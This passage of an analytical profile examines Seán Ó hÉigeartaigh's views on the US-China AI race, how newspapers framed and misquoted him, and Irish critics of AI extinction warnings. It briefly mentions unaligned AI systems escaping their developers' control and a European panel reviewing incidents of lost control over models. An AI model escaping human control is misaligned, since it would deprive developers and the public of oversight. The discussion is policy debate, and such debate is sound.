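His criticism of the companies is about who gains from the story of an AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that many of the story's most prominent promoters stand to benefit directly, through investments, looser rules and other kinds of influence. Liu's article gives examples. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's plan, and gave the race as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright limits on training data.

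The oldest case is from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

These cases show that companies find the narrative useful, but it could still be true. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the organisations she says shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

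A stronger reason for suspicion is that people use the race to justify opposite policies on chip exports, so invoking it does little to settle which policy is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and at a September 2025 event he called selling them "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed with him there. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted other countries to build on American technology. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

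### The case for racing, and his answer

The best argument for racing doesn't depend on what China is doing now, so someone can accept everything Liu says about the AI+ Initiative and still want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it. Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. A commission that advises Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. The idea behind both is that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and the second might never catch up. Beijing could change its plans in a few months, but if the United States had slowed down and given up its lead in chips and data centres, it would need years to get it back.

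Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that China is competing. He wrote in 2023 that AI was a strategic priority there and was likely to advance rapidly. Unlike the advocates of racing, he concluded from this that any international effort to manage AI had to include China, whose rules on generative AI he considered among the most robust in the world. He argues that those advocates are likely to create the rival they fear, and that a race makes it much harder for anyone to develop AGI carefully. He also argues that if an unaligned system escapes its developers' control, it won't matter much which country built it.

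His claim that the real race is between American companies also weakens the argument that slowing down would hand China the lead. A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to another company in California. A rule that bound all of them would slow the whole group, and the United States could accept that as long as China was some distance behind and pursuing a different goal.

It's hard to say how long that would be, and his evidence doesn't settle it. Chinese companies spend less on AGI partly because they can't get enough advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs with fewer chips and less capital. American export controls, designed by people who believed in the race, are one cause of the shortage. Some of China's apparent lack of interest may therefore result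 from a policy that Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks rests on a fiction, and China's aims might change if the controls were lifted.

Neither side can observe what Beijing would do in that case. Talking to Chinese officials would be one way to learn more. Liu noted that the US and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official discussions about AI, with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

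## How journalists present him, and the dispute in the Irish press

Most newspaper readers see only a sentence or two from Ó hÉigeartaigh, picked out by a reporter and printed under a headline someone else wrote. Framing is the choice of headline, label, quotation and opposing voice used to present a person or claim. It is easiest to study when the full original is public, as his statement on the Bletchley Declaration is.

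### What two reporters took from one statement

The statement is a little over 400 words long. *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, in the student-run science magazine The Oxford Scientist, quotes about 50 of them. *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, on the technology news site ITPro, also quotes about 50, with almost no overlap.

| Point in his statement | The Oxford Scientist | ITPro |
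|---|---|---|
| The declaration is an important step forward | Left out | Left out |
| Governments agree that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm | Quoted twice | Left out |
| Companies' safety policies lack detail | Reported without his name | Left out |
| Methods for evaluating AI are immature | Left out | Left out |
| Frontier risks must not crowd out present harms | Quoted | Left out |
| Agreement between very different countries is heartening | Left out | Left out |
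| Governments must now cooperate on concrete steps | A few words quoted | Quoted |
| The Seoul summit should work on international standards | Left out | Quoted |

The Oxford Scientist gave most prominence to a sentence from the first paragraph of Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement. It said that the declaration showed international consensus about significant risks from frontier AI, with the potential for catastrophic harms "if safety is not made a priority". The magazine quoted the whole sentence and printed it again in large type, but dropped the sentence before it, in which he welcomed the declaration and mentioned AI's benefits. In large type, where nothing shows that "It" means the declaration, the quotation looks like his own warning of catastrophe rather than an expression of pleasure that governments have agreed on something.

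To its credit, the magazine also quoted his line about present harms. It used another quotation more loosely. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, had said that the work of making AI respect human rights was yet to be done, and the article says Ó hÉigeartaigh "shared a similar sentiment" because he wrote that concrete governance steps needed to follow. He was writing about cooperation between governments in general.

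The ITPro article also presents him as a milder critic of the summit than he was. It mentions OpenAI's sacking and rehiring of Sam Altman in late November 2023, so it appeared about two weeks after his opinion piece, which complained about a club of wealthy countries. The article attributed that kind of criticism to other people. It presented him as a policy specialist with hopes for the next meeting, and readers wouldn't have guessed that he thought a catastrophe possible.

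### How a forecast became a fact

Both outlets at least quoted him accurately. He was not always quoted accurately in February 2018, when he and 25 other experts published their report on malicious uses of AI. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, quotes him as saying that the world "could become fraught with day-to-day hazards" because people misuse AI.

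The news agency AFP ran the sentence without the words "could become", which turned a forecast into a description of 2018. In its story, published on the security news site SecurityWeek as *Top Experts Warn Against 'Malicious Use' of AI*, he says that we live in a world fraught with such hazards. He had been careful with AFP's own reporter, saying that AI "may pose new threats" and that automated spear phishing "might become possible". The altered sentence, about day-to-day hazards, also comes just after a much less ordinary scenario in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills the German finance minister.

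The Daily Sabah (2018), a Turkish newspaper, quoted the sentence correctly but said that he "told the BBC". He may have repeated it to the BBC, but the wording comes from the press release. Anyone counting his interviews could easily mistake repeated uses of this one sentence for several separate interviews.

CNN's headline, *Control AI now or brace for nightmare future, experts warn* (Pham, 2018), was the most dramatic. The article itself was calmer, judging by an extract that an ethics blog copied the next day. Pham attributed Ó hÉigeartaigh's words to a statement, kept his qualifier "could become", and called his vision "somewhat less apocalyptic" than Elon Musk's. Musk had suggested that a race between countries for AI superiority could cause a world war, so it was easy to seem moderate by comparison.

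The alarm was already present in Cambridge's own press release, which had an alarming headline and called the report a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger". The university therefore shares the blame with headline writers.

### Labels and headlines

In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh held posts at both CSER and AI:FAR, so journalists could choose how to introduce him. New Thinking called him acting director of CSER, and ITPro used his AI:FAR title. The Oxford Scientist identified him only with CSER, although his statement had named AI:FAR. All three descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "existential risk" in CSER's full name will probably read even a remark about technical standards as part of a warning about extinction.

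CNN's headline made him one of several "experts". That label is fair but vague, because it doesn't say what he is an expert in.

Friendly outlets also emphasise extinction. London Futurists titled its episode "Human extinction: thinking the unthinkable", although the article it discussed explains why killing everyone would be hard. CSER described the Vision interview as being about "artificial intelligence and existential risk", though most of its first part was about fraud, propaganda and other misuse. Vision later republished the interview, calling it "prescient".

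### His Irish coverage

The Irish Times quoted him at some length in April 2023, in the week that President Biden addressed the Irish parliament and spoke of AI's "enormous promise and enormous concern". The article's headline, *AI could be the next industrial revolution* (2023), echoes one of his quotations. He had said that AI's potential was on the scale of the internet, and that there was "a possibility in a 10-year time frame, if progress continues" of something like the industrial revolution. The word "could" partly conveys those conditions, but the headline omits the ten-year time frame.

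The paper garbled his title, calling him "director of AI at the Futures and Responsibility programme". It also wrote that he "admits to being on the bullish end of the spectrum", which is an odd description of someone who had just signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems, unless "bullish" means that he expected AI to change a great deal, for better or worse. He called himself "enthusiastic and troubled". He hoped AI would relieve people of drudgery but feared it would make large amounts of work uneconomic.

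He was sceptical that AGI was imminent, but thought people now had to take such questions "somewhat seriously". Nobody in the article accused him of exaggerating, and a senior government source compared AI to the arrival of nuclear power. Patricia Scanlon, Ireland's AI ambassador, said that people who claim to know exactly what will happen in five or ten years aren't being truthful. He had spoken only of a possibility, so her remark doesn't really apply to him.

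No transcript or listing shows that RTÉ has interviewed him, though it may well have. When an RTÉ podcast discussed the extinction claim in June 2023, Barry O'Sullivan, a professor of computer science at University College Cork, responded to it, according to the Insight Centre's *Barry O’Sullivan talks to the RTÉ podcast about AI* (2023).

### O'Sullivan's case against extinction warnings

O'Sullivan has worked on AI since the 1990s. He was vice-chair of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose work informed the AI Act, which Ó hÉigeartaigh now helps to enforce. In the week that Ó hÉigeartaigh called extinction "a valid concern" at the Dublin Tech Summit, O'Sullivan told Silicon Republic that the existential threat narrative was "at best, irresponsible". He was responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

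His main argument is that AI's current harms get too little attention. AI can already amplify human bias, and he wants people to work on making automated decisions fair, transparent and accountable. According to the Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says*, he planned to tell an Irish parliamentary committee that people hear constantly about extreme risks but too little about racial and gender bias, mental health and social media.

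Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, gave eolas Magazine an example of such a harm. AI systems rated a sentence in African-American Vernacular English as "lazy" and "dirty", but the same sentence in standard English as "intelligent" and "brilliant". If an employer used a system like that to sort job applications, it would hurt people now, and recognising that harm doesn't require a forecast about AGI.

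O'Sullivan also thinks the technology is much weaker than the warnings imply. In Fox's *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor*, he says that most AI systems are less smart than a pet dog and have already learned from nearly all the information available. He calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "totally nuts". He says the people building it would try to turn it off if they really believed that.

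He repeated the message after Bletchley, when he told Newstalk's listeners to "relax", as reported by Wilson (2023) in *'Relax'*. An Irish Examiner headline from the following spring, *UCC expert says AI fear 'misleading and silly'* (2024), is blunter. In the Irish Examiner's *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions*, he says that superintelligence won't arrive in 20 years and perhaps not in 100, and that climate change is a much more immediate danger. But he is more conciliatory when he adds that talking about doomsday scenarios is "in a sense" a good thing because it focuses people on preventing them, which is hard to reconcile with calling the warnings irresponsible.

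### The charge that fear is marketing

By 2026, Irish critics were asking who profits from the warnings. In May, Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) reported that a study by Birhane's laboratory and colleagues abroad had identified 27 patterns in how the industry influences regulation and public debate.

In June Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, suggested a global pause in AI development would probably be good if every company joined in. Birhane called this a "clever marketing trick" in the Irish Examiner article *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. She said there was "no substantial evidence" of the autonomy Anthropic described, since people still had to check the models' work. She argued that the company was shifting responsibility from its designers to a computer by presenting Claude as nearly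 independent. Ian Dodson, who runs a Dublin training company, was less critical in the same article. He thought Anthropic's interests happened to match the public's, though he didn't expect an apocalypse either.

In September, someone who had left Anthropic claimed that AI could kill everyone. Rascoe (2026) asked an academic about the claim on American public radio, in *Could AI kill us all?* A day later, The Irish Times (2026) carried a New York Times report, under the headline *‘Gambling with our lives’*, on similar fears among researchers at big technology companies.

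That same week the Irish Examiner published a reply, *Fear of AI is the best advert* (Judge, 2026). Judge argued that fear could help OpenAI and Anthropic before their expected stock market listings, because a threat to jobs suggests future revenue that would justify their valuations, and talk of existential risk gives them a pretext to restrict competitors.

The mockery continued in December, when O'Connell (2026) complained in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that the people issuing warnings never seem able to name a project or company to shut down, or a person to sanction.

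### How well the criticisms fit him

In the articles above, O'Sullivan criticizes the Center for AI Safety and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and doesn't mention Ó hÉigeartaigh. Some of the criticism doesn't apply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, because he has no model to turn off and he signed the letter asking for a pause. He also helped grade six companies by name and gave Meta an F, which is more specific than the warnings O'Connell has in mind.

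Ó hÉigeartaigh and O'Sullivan disagree less than their quotations suggest about whether talk of extreme risks distracts from present harms. In his opinion piece on the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that extreme risks are "attention-grabbing" but "must not distract from existing challenges" such as social bias, hate speech and misinformation during elections. This is consistent with O'Sullivan's view, though he could point out that the paragraph begins with "Lastly" and so puts present harms last, which he objects to.

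Neither man has offered much evidence on the empirical question of whether extinction warnings take attention from bias. The evidence from the Bletchley summit is mixed. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, a critic of the focus on existential risk, wrote on social media that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the declaration. But the Oxford Scientist judged that the summit itself had largely overlooked problems such as unfair uses of AI in the justice system.

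The marketing charge is harder for him to answer. He is as suspicious of the companies as Birhane is, and has accused them of profiting from the story of a race with China. But Judge's argument is about who benefits, so it applies even to a warning from an academic with nothing to sell. He also wants regulators with powers like those over new medicines, which would cost a start-up proportionally more than OpenAI. That burden is a reason to design the rules carefully, but it doesn't make the danger less likely.

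Birhane's claim about evidence has become harder to defend. Four months after she made it, the European panel that Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs met to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Her point about accountability still holds, because a company that loses control of a model remains responsible for it.

On climate change, O'Sullivan and Ó hÉigeartaigh differ mostly in emphasis, and both can be right. O'Sullivan is comparing how immediate the dangers are, and climate change is already hurting people. In his article, Ó hÉigeartaigh considers which dangers could kill everyone, and finds that climate change is very unlikely to do so directly. They do disagree about jobs. O'Sullivan says that no technology has ever destroyed more jobs than it created, but Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that people can retrain fast enough this time.

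Their deepest disagreement is about when much more capable AI might arrive. The gap was fairly small in April 2023, since both doubted that AGI was close. Two years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh would no longer dismiss early dates, while O'Sullivan still ruled out superintelligence for at least 20 years. The comparison with pet dogs is much less convincing now that AI agents can complete software projects. Their progress weakens the case for waiting, because regulation takes years, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. O'Sullivan's expert group began its work on AI ethics in 2018, and EU countries were still negotiating the AI Act five years later.
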